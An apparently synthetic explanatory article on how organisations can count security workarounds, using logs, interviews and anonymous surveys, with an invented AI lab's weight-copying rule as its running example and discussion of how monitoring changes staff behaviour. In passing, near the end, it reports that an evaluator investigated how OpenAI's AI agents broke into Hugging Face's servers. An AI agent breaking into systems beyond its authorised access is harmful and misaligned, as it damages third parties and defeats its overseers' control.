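# Measuring Security Workarounds with Logs, Interviews and Anonymous Surveys

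## What security workarounds are and why they are hard to count

A security workaround is a way of getting work done that bypasses a control, without intent to steal or harm. A control is a technical barrier or written rule meant to protect systems or data, such as a password prompt or a policy against copying customer files to a private laptop. Researchers have found workarounds in large companies and hospitals, usually unseen by the people who run security. An organisation that wants to know whether staff follow its rules therefore has to find a way to count workarounds.

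An employee of a large multinational company described a typical workaround. A new team member needed several of the company's systems to do his job, but he didn't get his own access until about four months later, when he was about to leave. In the meantime, he used other people's logins. Thirteen employees mentioned similar arrangements in the 118 interviews that Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed for *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2014).

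The company's logs for those four months would probably look normal. Each time the newcomer logged in, the system received a valid username and password for an authorized account and recorded a successful login by the account's owner. No login failed, so nobody had a reason to investigate. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) notes that companies tend to monitor whether each person's permissions are still appropriate, and the colleague's were. The security team would have seen only another account request in the queue. The newcomer's manager may well have known about the sharing, since some managers in the 2013 interviews called it common and acceptable for people new to a project to use someone else's credentials until their own arrived. Staff could break a rule against sharing accounts for months in this way without any log entry marking it as a breach.

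### Where a workaround begins and ends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a glossary definition of *security control* close to the one above: a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. This includes written rules as well as locks and passwords, and staff can break a written rule without having to get past a technical barrier.

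When an organisation authorises and records a departure from a rule, that departure is an approved exception, not a workaround, even if the two look identical from outside. If a security officer had signed a note letting the newcomer use a colleague's login for four months, the newcomer would have typed the same things, but it would not have counted as a workaround.

Mistakes are also different from workarounds. Someone who mistypes an address and sends a confidential file to a stranger didn't mean to do so, whereas someone using a workaround chose it to get the job done. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency draws a similar distinction in *Defining Insider Threats* between accidental insiders and negligent ones, who generally know the policies and choose to ignore them. But the negligent category doesn't fit workarounds well, because it includes losing a memory stick as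 well as letting someone follow you through a secure door, and only the second could be a way of getting work done. "Negligent" also suggests that the worker is at fault, which is a poor description of a man whose employer left him without an account for four months.

People can work around a security rule without knowing it exists. *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) is about users who knowingly violate policy without malicious intentions. A count of workarounds must also include unknowing violations, because a file copied to the wrong place is just as exposed when the person who copied it had never heard of the rule.

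Theft and sabotage differ from workarounds in their purpose, and purpose leaves few traces. 

*Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) mentions a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. Where clinicians share codes all day to treat patients, one dishonest use is hard to tell from the honest ones. This gives security teams a reason to care even about workarounds that do no damage themselves. Kirlappos and colleagues make the general point that widespread non-compliance creates noise in which signs of an attack are hard to detect.

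The same distinctions apply inside companies that build AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A weight-access rule sets out who may read, copy or move the weights, and under what conditions. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with that framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that tells the public its staff follow its weight-access rules therefore has a legal reason, as well as a security reason, to find out whether they do.

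### Why staff bypass controls

Kirlappos and his co-authors trace non-compliance to three causes: staff do not know the rule or the risk behind it, compliance takes too much effort, or compliance is impossible.

Ignorance often means misunderstanding the technology. The Windows password on a company laptop only controlled who could log in, but employees in the 2013 study believed it also protected the files stored on the laptop, so they carried sensitive files on public transport.

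The burden of following security rules is mostly the time it takes. Kirlappos and colleagues gave 1,256 employees a scenario in which a work group had to share a large volume of files before a deadline, but correcting the access permissions would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6 per cent, was to email the restricted archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose it also rated it the second riskiest option. All the options broke the rules, so the survey did not measure how many employees would have waited the week, and a choice in an imagined scenario is weaker evidence than a choice at work. Still, the ratings suggest that staff sometimes bypass controls even when they recognise the risk.

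In other cases, employees could not follow the rules however hard they tried. The same company issued encrypted memory sticks that were too small for the files people had to move, and some employees copied files to their laptops because their network drives had no space left.

The newcomer who borrowed logins could be classed as finding compliance either too burdensome or impossible. He could in principle have waited for his account, but he would then have done almost none of his job. Hospitals have the same gap between starting work and receiving access. In *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017) asked medical staff why they had used a colleague's password. Among interns, 83 per cent said that they had no account of their own although they needed the system for their duties, compared with 33 per cent of the other participants.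 The figure for nurses was 10 per cent. The survey did not establish when in their careers respondents had used the passwords, so the comparison between professions is rough, but such a large difference suggests that slow registration accounts for much of the sharing.

Security-conscious employees who think they cannot comply with a policy often devise their own alternative, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". The security team and higher management are usually unaware of it. The alternative is a compromise between doing the job and managing the risks that staff understand, and it can be less secure than they think. For example, an employee may move a file on an unencrypted memory stick and then delete it, unaware that someone else could recover it. *“Shadow Security” as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (2015) reports further examples from a second organisation.

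The cause of a workaround also affects who is able to report it. An employee who has never heard of the rule can answer a questionnaire honestly and report nothing. Someone who skipped a slow procedure to meet a deadline knows what happened but may not say so.

### Why the number is hard to get

People who know about workarounds have good reasons to keep quiet. Hassidim and colleagues point out that medical staff may be liable for sharing a password, and also for failing to report that someone else did, so even a bystander takes a risk by speaking. They therefore asked participants whether anyone had ever shared a password with them, because asking whether they had shared one themselves might suggest guilt. Of 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6 per cent) said yes. This is not a rate for any particular hospital. About 2,500 people had seen the invitation, those who replied may have had a prior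 interest in the subject, and the question covered a whole career.

*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021), a Dutch hospital study, had quite different results. The researchers never saw anyone share login details, and most of the people they interviewed denied doing it, but five members of the support team said it happened. Sharing may have been rare in that hospital, or the people who did it may not have wanted to tell an interviewer.

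Managers also have reasons not to report workarounds, since they too are responsible for getting the work done. In 2013, Kirlappos and colleagues mentioned a company that publicly threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its principal security rules. If the company had carried out the threat, it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month, and managers who reported every breach would soon have lost their teams.

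Other people don't mention workarounds because they don't recognize them as workarounds. Koppel and colleagues found that workarounds were the norm in healthcare, that most workplaces did not notice them, and that staff often taught them to one another as correct practice. In some emergency departments, they saw supply rooms with the lock code written on the door so that clinicians wouldn't be stuck outside trying to remember it. A nurse who learned the code from the door on the first day of work may never think of it as a security matter.

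Telemetry, the records that computers, networks and services automatically produce about their use, does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Logs are its most familiar form. But organisations mostly keep these records for purposes other than counting workarounds. In *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a NIST draft, Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) list optimising system performance, recording users' actions and investigating malicious activity among the functions of logs. They add that logs can help to identify policy violations, and some violations are obvious from the logs. In many cases, however, a log entry establishes only that an event took place. Whether the event broke a rule depends on facts recorded elsewhere or not at all, such as who was at the keyboard or whether a manager had authorised an exception by email.

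An accurate record can depend on a workaround, as it does at one of the hospitals in Koppel and colleagues' work. Nurses there take patients from a preparation area to the operating room, two minutes away, and the operating staff want the time of transfer to the minute. When the records were on paper, nurses wrote down the current time plus two minutes before they set off. The electronic system that replaced the paper does not accept future times, so nurses stay logged in, turn off the monitor, move the patient and come back to enter the time. The patient's record is accurate, but a logged-in computer has been left unattended, and a log of logins and logouts would show only that the nurse's session lasted a few minutes longer.

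Lastly, workarounds are hard to count because a lack of complaints looks like compliance. Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations did not assess how their controls affected daily work once the controls were in place, and warned that management may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. A successful workaround removes the reason to complain. A newcomer with a borrowed login, for example, can do his job and has less reason to chase the help desk. Some employees had complained and got nowhere. One had raised concerns about memory sticks and about a contractor who received a laptop with a director's files still on it, but felt that nobody listened. When a security team receives no reports, staff may be following the rules or may have stopped expecting an answer.

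### Ways of counting, and an invented lab

Koppel and colleagues concluded that to understand workarounds, researchers had to talk to clinicians and watch them work, as well as study computer rules and access logs. Logs cover every user's recorded sessions, but include only the events that someone configured the system to record. Interviews, often combined with observation, reveal what people do and why, but only for the fairly small number who agree to talk. With surveys, researchers can put the same questions to many people and estimate the proportion who use workarounds, provided that enough people answer and that they answer truthfully.

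An example with known numbers makes it easier to see what each method would find and miss. In this invented example, 400 people at an AI lab have access to model weights. In one quarter they open 20,000 sessions, counting one session each time someone connects to the systems that hold the weights. Forty of them use workarounds, in a total of 100 sessions. The other 19,900 sessions either follow the lab's weight-access rules or fall under an approved exception.

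The lab's security team does not know the 100 or the 40. Most of the 20,000 sessions look alike in its logs, and the team's 400 colleagues may not want to talk about how they work.

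## Turning a rule into something that can be counted

Before the invented lab can look for its 100 workaround sessions, it has to decide what counts as one. One of its weight-access rules is that "weights may be copied only to approved storage". To turn this rule into a number, the security team has to state it precisely, list the acts that break it and the occasions on which it applies, remove approved exceptions, set a time period and choose a rate. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) recommends recording such choices in a standard format, with fields for each measure's scope, formula, timing and data source, so that others can repeat the measurement. The example is simplified so that all 100 sessions broke this one rule.

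### From the rule to a rate

"Approved storage" can be a dated list of named locations, so that the team can check whether a location was on the list on the day of the copy. "Copied" is harder to define. While a model is in training, the lab regularly saves its weights in files called checkpoints. The lab has to decide whether the rule covers part of a checkpoint, or a temporary copy that a program makes automatically. Suppose it decides that the rule covers any copy a person makes of all or part of a checkpoint. Then copying a checkpoint to a laptop or to a team drive that isn't on the list breaks the rule, but reading the weights where they are stored does not.

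Dutch researchers drew up a similar list for hospital drug rounds, in which nurses scan bar codes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. Their study plan, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Observers could not easily record that on a form, so they counted departures from each ward's written procedures. When planning the study, the researchers assumed a workaround rate of 8 per cent. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reported at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7 per cent. The list of acts was broad, ranging from not scanning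 at all to ignoring an alert.

The next step is to list the occasions when someone could have broken the rule, which form the denominator. The lab counts each of its 20,000 sessions as one occasion, since anyone connected to the systems could copy weights. It could instead count only the sessions in which someone copied a checkpoint. If there were 2,000 of those, the same 100 workarounds would give a rate of 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The higher rate would better measure whether people who copy weights put them in the right place.

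Different acts can need different denominators, even within one system. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, used a month of logs from four US hospitals to count overrides, in which a nurse records a dose without a confirming scan. Nurses overrode the medicine scan in 10.3 per cent of 307,698 drug administrations. They overrode the patient scan on 4.2 per cent of the 142,203 occasions when a patient received one or more drugs. Dividing the patient overrides by the number of drug administrations instead would have given a rate of about 2 per cent.

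The team then compares the apparent workarounds with the lab's register of approved exceptions. Each entry should name the person, the weights, the destination and the dates, and the team needs a policy on entries added after the copy. The team removes sessions covered by an exception from the numerator but can keep them in the denominator, as in the lab's total of 20,000. This choice hardly affects the rate when exceptions are rare, but if they covered half of all sessions, dropping those sessions from the denominator would double the rate to 1 per cent.

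The length of the period matters most when measuring the share of people who have used a workaround at least once. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of fake phishing emails that a US health system sent to its own staff as a test. After the first month, 9.7 per cent of the 19,789 employees had clicked on a link. After the eighth, 56 per cent had done so at least once. Clicking on a phishing link isn't a workaround, but the same arithmetic applies, because a longer period gives each person more chances to be counted and anyone counted once stays in the count.

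The lab therefore cannot work out an annual figure from the 40 people who used workarounds in one quarter. The annual share of people would be 10 per cent if the same 40 used workarounds every quarter, but 40 per cent if a different 40 did so each time. The share of sessions would be 0.5 per cent in both cases, provided the numbers of sessions and workarounds stayed the same from quarter to quarter.

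The period should also include busy times. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the evening drug round as on the morning one, so observers who came only in the morning would have underestimated how common workarounds were.

### Choosing between the rates

The lab can now calculate three figures for the quarter. Forty of 400 people (10 per cent) used a workaround at least once. Workarounds occurred in 100 of 20,000 sessions (0.5 per cent). Those 40 people averaged 2.5 workaround sessions each (100 ÷ 40).

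The share of people who have broken the rule helps the lab decide how widely to act. If one in ten people with weight access has broken it, the lab should look at the rule and the storage the lab provides, as well as the individuals. The share of sessions is better for judging whether a change has worked, because it accounts for how much people use the systems. If the lab adds more approved storage and the number of sessions doubles, the number of workarounds could rise even if a smaller share of sessions involved one.

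The average of 2.5 gives some idea of whether workarounds are one-off events or habits, but the lab also needs the full distribution. Forty people with two or three workarounds each could produce that average, and so could 39 people with one each and one person with 61. In the second case, the lab should first find out what that person is trying to do.

"99.5 per cent of sessions complied" and "one in ten people with access to the weights broke the rule" are both true of the same quarter, but quoted alone, the first makes the lab look safe and the second makes it look reckless. Real data also show how a small share of occasions can affect a large share of people. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied a login system at a Californian university that asks users to confirm each login on their phone. Unfinished confirmations caused 4.35 per cent of logins to fail, but 25 of 57 survey respondents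 (43.86 per cent) said they had experienced a failed login at least once. The two percentages come from different samples, and the survey question had no fixed period, so nobody can convert one into the other.

The denominator for people also needs cleaning. Ho and colleagues removed inactive accounts, because their owners could not have clicked on anything and counting them would have made the failure rate look lower. They also removed clicks made by Microsoft's automatic link checker. If 100 of the lab's 400 people never opened a session in the quarter, the 40 would make up 13.3 per cent of those who did. The lab can report that figure as well, but it should keep 400 as the denominator for its share of people, since the rule covers everyone with access.

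### How faults show in the data

When a rule is ambiguous, the count depends on who does the counting. The Dutch hospitals had different instructions for a patient who was asleep or away when the medicine was due. One told nurses to leave the medicine at the bedside and register it as given. Two others told them not to give it and to write a note, and the fourth had no instructions for this situation. The same act could be compliant in one hospital, a workaround in another and impossible to classify in the fourth.

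At the lab, the unclear case might be a drive that the security team set up but never added to the approved list. Reviewers may be handling such cases inconsistently if two of them classify the same sessions differently, or if the rate jumps when a new reviewer takes over. The team can test for this by giving two reviewers the same sample before the real count begins. It should also publish the number of cases it leaves out as unclear. Koppel and colleagues excluded 1,376 medicine overrides, some because the nurse's stated reason was ambiguous. Including them would have raised the rate from 10.3 to 10.8 per cent, so readers can see that the exclusions made little difference.

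Unrecorded exceptions usually show up as clusters. Suppose a manager tells five engineers in a chat message that they may use a certain drive for a week, and nobody enters this in the register. The team will find that all five copied files to that drive in the same week, and all five will give the same explanation. These copies count as workarounds, since an approved exception has to be on record, but the lab needs better record-keeping more than stricter enforcement. The opposite fault is a register full of broad exceptions that never expire. The workaround rate then falls while the number of exceptions rises, which is a good reason to report both.

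Without a denominator, the count rises and falls with the amount of work. If the lab finds 100 workarounds in 20,000 sessions one quarter and 150 in 40,000 the next, the rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375 per cent, even though the higher count makes the rule seem to be failing. A count can also depend on how many teams report, and NIST warns against relying on an incident database that only a few parts of an organisation fill in.

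Sometimes the data support only one of the two denominators. In the logs that Prapty and Tsudik used, 49,942 of 96,048 entries had no user ID. They could still use those entries to calculate how often logins failed, but not to follow individual users. A lab with similar logs could calculate a share of sessions but not a reliable share of people. Separately, the method can still miss workarounds even when the logs are complete.

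### Grading by severity

All the rates so far count every workaround equally. Suppose 99 of the lab's 100 cases involved fragments of an old test model on an unlisted internal drive, and in the remaining case someone copied a complete, usable checkpoint of an unreleased model to a laptop. If the lab finds 50 workarounds next quarter, and five involve complete checkpoints on laptops, the rate has halved but the lab is in a much worse position.

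The team could grade each case by what the person copied and who could reach the copy. A complete unreleased checkpoint outside the lab's own systems would be high severity, the same checkpoint on unlisted internal storage would be medium, and fragments of a test model on that storage would be low. Koppel and colleagues took a first step toward this in their hospital study by listing 15 types of workaround and the errors each could lead to. Skipping the patient scan, for example, could result in giving medicine to the wrong patient. Their list identifies the kind of harm, but grading severity also requires estimating how large the harm could be. Grades should depend on the possible harm, not on whether any followed, because a checkpoint on a laptop is exposed even if nobody loses the laptop.

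The number of cases in each grade is a real count, so the lab should report it directly, for example as "1 high, 0 medium, 99 low", and investigate the high case individually. If the lab instead scored the grades 1, 2 and 3 and reported the average, these cases would give 1.02, which would suggest that nothing serious happened that quarter. The average also has no clear meaning, because the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. NIST treats such scales as rankings rather than measurements.

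### How the definition changes the finding

A Swedish survey shows that the choice of definition can affect conclusions about causes as well as totals. In *Workarounds and trade-offs in information security*, Woltjer (2017) surveyed a nationwide sample of 156 white-collar workers with the help of Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency. The study separated workarounds as improvisation from workarounds as non-compliance, and compared each with how much conflict respondents saw between information security and their other goals.

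People who saw more conflict between security and work tended to report more workarounds under both definitions, but the correlation was weaker for improvisation (0.351) than for non-compliance (0.536). (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Conflict shared about 12 per cent of its variation with improvisation and about 29 per cent with non-compliance (the correlations squared). A researcher who asked only about improvisation would have thought conflict mattered much less. People with more security expertise also tended to report more improvisation (r = 0.257), so some of it may be skilled staff filling gaps in the rules.

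With 156 respondents, the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly, at roughly 0.21 to 0.48 for improvisation and 0.41 to 0.64 for non-compliance. The answers are self-reported and depend on how the questions were worded, and a correlation cannot establish that conflict causes workarounds. Still, a lab that wants to know whether staff follow its copying rule should count non-compliance and separately record improvisations that break no rule.

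### Measuring the friction that controls cause

If people bypass controls because the controls conflict with their work, an organisation has reason to measure that conflict directly. Researchers call the burden that controls place on work "security friction", and their results depend heavily on which part of it they measure.

Hastings, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication*, used the logs of a university that had made its phone-based login stricter. Instead of tapping to approve a login, users now had to type a two-digit number into an app. The average login took 3.5 seconds in the academic year before the change and 4.2 seconds in the year after, so by that measure the new procedure barely slowed users down. But the share of logins that failed rose from 10.2 to 17.9 per cent, and the average time before someone tried again after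 a failure rose from 35 to 81 minutes.

The change may not explain all of this. The procedure for logins confirmed by text message stayed the same, but they also failed more often (4.8 per cent, up from 2.6), and the average time away after a failure rose from 10 to 24 minutes. Those increases are proportionally about as large as the ones for the app. Hastings and colleagues found that the rise in text-message failures almost disappeared when they controlled for whether people logged in from a phone or a computer.

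Prapty and Tsudik found that a phone confirmation took an average of 7.82 seconds when they excluded the slowest 5 per cent of cases, and 9.29 seconds when they included them. Excluding extreme values makes sense for describing a typical login, but the slowest logins may be the ones that make people look for a workaround.

Surveys can pick up burdens that logs don't record. In *Case Study*, Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues asked employees at a German car-parts site about stress and about lost time, concentration, motivation and willingness to innovate. They received 182 valid responses from a site with 700 employees, and do not present the results as representative. The most useful question was an open one about which rules got in the way, and 65 people named 125 problems. Authentication came up most often, but 16 people complained that the permitted ways of transferring data were too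 restrictive, and a rule on copying weights might provoke similar complaints.

*Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (Youssef, 2025) proposes a single score for the friction caused by login policies. It tests the score on simulated data for 1,200 users, so the results cannot show whether the score matches what real employees experience.

For its copying rule, the invented lab could start with a simpler measure, such as how many days teams wait for new approved storage after requesting it. If most of the 40 people work in the teams that wait longest, the lab should try filling those teams' requests faster before it tightens the rule.

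## How monitoring and discipline change what staff do and report

To check whether the 40 people work in the teams that wait longest for storage, the invented lab has to know who they are. A manager could use the same list of names to discipline them. Staff will realise this, and how they expect the list to be used will affect how they work and what they admit to. Some will follow the rules more carefully because someone is checking. Others may use the same workarounds where nobody keeps records, break more rules out of resentment, or stop mentioning problems. The lab's count would fall if staff hid their workarounds or stopped reporting problems, just as it would if they took more care, but the weights would be safer only if they took more care.

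### Settling the terms first

Before it collects anything, the lab should decide who will see names, what can lead to discipline and how long it will keep the records. An engineer who admits to a workaround in an interview can't take the admission back if the terms change a month later. Changing the terms also spoils comparisons over time. Suppose 40 people report a workaround in the first quarter's survey, a director then demands their names, and only 20 do in the next. The lab can't tell from the survey alone whether the copying rule is working better or 20 people have learned to keep quiet.

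The measurement team can count people as well as sessions by using a code for each person instead of a name. One or two analysts could hold the key that matches codes to names, while managers see only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals.

If the team deletes the codes every quarter, it can't work out what share of people had a breach during the year. Keeping the codes for a year would make that possible, but it would also create a year-long record of each person's breaches, which a later manager or a court might demand. Either choice is defensible if staff know about it. The security team will probably keep the original logs for longer, since it needs them to investigate intrusions. The terms should include this too, because otherwise staff may take a promise to delete the measurement file as a promise to delete the logs.

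Discipline is the hardest of these terms to write. The lab can't credibly threaten to punish every violation, since one company would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to do so. It also can't promise complete immunity, because it can't ignore a serious breach just because a measurement exercise revealed it. If someone has copied a complete unreleased checkpoint to a laptop, the security team has to secure that copy the same day, which means contacting the person, though not necessarily punishing them. The terms could state that the lab will refer evidence of theft, sabotage or deliberate concealment to investigators, call immediately about a dangerous copy, and take no action against individuals for ordinary workarounds. Someone outside the measurement team should decide borderline cases.

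Employers often explain little about the monitoring they already do. For *My Privacy for their Security* (2022), Stegman, Trottier and colleagues surveyed 258 people in Canada and the United States who used employer-provided security software, and interviewed another 22. Such software can record which applications people use and which websites they visit. The survey respondents described 585 cases of using a particular product. They said their employer had told them nothing about where the software got its data in 30 per cent of these cases, and had told them clearly in only 20 per cent.

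Thirteen of the 22 interviewees underestimated what their software collected. The interviewers judged this by the products' advertised features. An employer might have switched some of those off, so a few interviewees may have been right about their own laptops. One interviewee had used a work device to look up addresses for medical appointments and asked, "Is that history getting stored and who has access to that?"

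About 32 per cent of the survey respondents said they were concerned about their privacy. Among the interviewees, who answered after hearing what the software could do, 11 of 22 were concerned and two more somewhat concerned. The researchers had picked interviewees with a range of views, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an employer shouldn't take a lack of complaints about monitoring as informed consent. Most respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks and had a background in IT, so other employees may well know less about what monitoring software can do.

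### Deterrence

Monitoring can make people follow rules. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, studied a radio-based system that records whether hospital staff clean their hands when they should. Seventy-one units in 42 hospitals switched it on at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. Their data covered more than 20 million occasions that called for hand cleaning. Compliance rose substantially after a unit began monitoring, and more so in units where staff already had strong norms about hand hygiene.

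The benefit of monitoring grew for nearly two years and then gradually shrank. In the nine units that stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its original level. Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggested in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that fear of penalties may have replaced the staff's own motivation, so that neither remained once monitoring ended, but said the team had no data on the psychology. Nine units is also a small sample, and the hospitals' reasons for ending monitoring there may have affected compliance too. Still, a lab that monitors copying closely for one quarter to measure it, and then stops, may leave staff less careful than before.

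The threat of detection doesn't influence everyone. Nagin and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, tested this at a US telemarketing company whose callers asked people to donate to a non-profit organisation. The study involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers earned bonuses for pledges, and managers phoned some donors to confirm them. The company deducted unconfirmed pledges from callers' bonus totals, but during the experiment it reported fewer than it had found, which made cheating look safer than it was. A significant fraction of the callers responded by cheating more, but many did not.

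There is a good argument for monitoring access to model weights even if most staff would behave well without it, because the small fraction who would not may be enough to cause serious harm.

Consequences matter as well as detection. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2013), 91 students took home boxes of euro coins and recorded each coin's value and country of origin, usually for €20. One group had no checks, while in a second the researchers checked one of the four boxes and deducted €1 for more than ten mistakes. In a third, they deducted €15 for more than two. The €1 penalty did not improve the work, but the €15 penalty cut mistakes by 40 per cent. If everyone at the lab knows that taking a complete checkpoint home has no consequences, logging it may not deter anyone.

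### Movement to unrecorded places

When a recorded count falls, staff may have stopped the behaviour or moved it to where it isn't recorded. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, point out that using monitoring software to stop staff browsing the web for fun at work has become less important because they can now browse on their own phones. The employer's records could therefore show less browsing even if staff spent just as much time on it.

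US airport screeners reacted to cameras in a related way. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* describes how the Transportation Security Administration installed cameras after receiving more than 7,000 complaints about missing property in 2009. Michel Anteby, a professor at the university, and Curtis Chan found that screeners tried to avoid their managers' notice, and that managers saw this as a reason for more surveillance. Their qualitative study documents this cycle but does not estimate how common it is.

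There is less evidence about security rules in particular. *BYOD Security* (Downer and Bhattacharya, 2022) cites earlier studies in which employees admitted to exploiting loopholes in the rules for personal devices when they disagreed with those rules or found them hard to use. These admissions show that some employees exploit loopholes, but not how much their behavior changes when monitoring begins.

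At the invented lab, the number of sessions with recorded workarounds might fall from 100 to 60 after the security team announces closer monitoring. If teams still wait as long for approved storage, the lab should be suspicious of the drop, because staff have the same reason to use workarounds as before. A real improvement is more plausible if the waiting time has fallen too.

### Resentment that increases rule-breaking

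Belot and Schröder's students also chose their own deadline for returning the coins. Monitoring raised the share who returned them late by 35 per cent, and the increase was similar whether the penalty for mistakes was €1 or €15. More careful work might explain the lateness in the €15 group, but not in the €1 group, whose work was no better. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted by returning the coins late, which carried no penalty.

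Another possible reason is that monitored students usually had to return on another day for the rest of their pay, which in the €1 group meant a second trip for one euro. About 10 per cent of all participants stole coins, and monitoring made no detectable difference. But with only about nine thieves in the experiment, anything but a large change would have been hard to detect.

Across many workplaces, the average link between monitoring and misconduct is small. Siegel and colleagues combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis. Eleven of these, with 2,815 people, measured counterproductive behaviour such as wasting time or breaking workplace norms. Monitored staff did slightly more of it (r = 0.09, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). This correlation accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. Monitored staff also had slightly more stress (r = 0.11)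 and slightly lower job satisfaction (r = −0.10), but monitoring had almost no relationship with performance (r = −0.01).

Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the correlation would fall between −0.22 and 0.40 in about 95 per cent of settings, so monitoring would go with less misconduct in some workplaces and considerably more in others. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory, so the correlation may partly reflect employers monitoring more closely where staff already break rules. The misconduct figures also came from employees themselves or their co-workers, some of whom may not have answered honestly.

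In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 US employees and found more rule-breaking among those whose employers monitored them. To test whether monitoring leads to rule-breaking or follows it, they ran an experiment with 200 other employees. They gave everyone a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who believed they were being monitored cheated more.

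Resentment may be only part of the explanation. People under surveillance were more likely to say the person overseeing it was responsible for their behaviour, which suggests they felt less responsible themselves. They cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers. Participants in their experiment did a short task for strangers, so staff who care about an AI lab's security may react differently.

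The purpose of monitoring seems to matter too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which performance fell and deviant behaviour rose when supervisors used monitoring to control staff. It contrasts this with using the data to help people develop. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that staff had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring with no stated purpose was not associated with better performance.

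This is another reason to tell staff why the lab wants to count workarounds. The lab should also avoid giving each team a target for its workaround rate. In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring was more strongly linked to low job satisfaction where staff had performance targets (−0.25) than where they had none (−0.08). A target would also give managers a reason to discourage honest reports.

### Silence about problems

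A chilling effect occurs when people hold back legitimate speech, reports or work because they fear surveillance or punishment. It especially harms studies of workarounds, because the people who know why a rule fails have often broken it themselves.

People may leave many errors unreported. In 2001, for example, Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers, with protection from punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, says that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. A sudden rise in errors is very unlikely to explain the increase, but it can't all be attributed to the protection from punishment, because the new law also made reporting compulsory.

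A prominent recent dispute over such fears in AI is at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the company called the firings a response to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

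The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for prioritising safety.

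Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They say she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If colleagues believe that account, they may conclude that reporting a mistake is dangerous, whatever OpenAI's actual reasons were.

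The three feared that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and asked the company to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI maintains that its policies were clear. Both sides therefore consider it important that staff can know the rules in advance.

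None of this measures a chilling effect. The letter records what three people who had just lost their jobs feared about their colleagues' state of mind. Showing an effect would require data such as the number of internal safety reports before and after the dismissals, or answers to the same anonymous question at both times, preferably alongside the same data from another company. October 2026 might still be a poor baseline, because some staff may have been holding back two years earlier. In an interview with Fortune (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks).

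### How aviation separates learning from punishment

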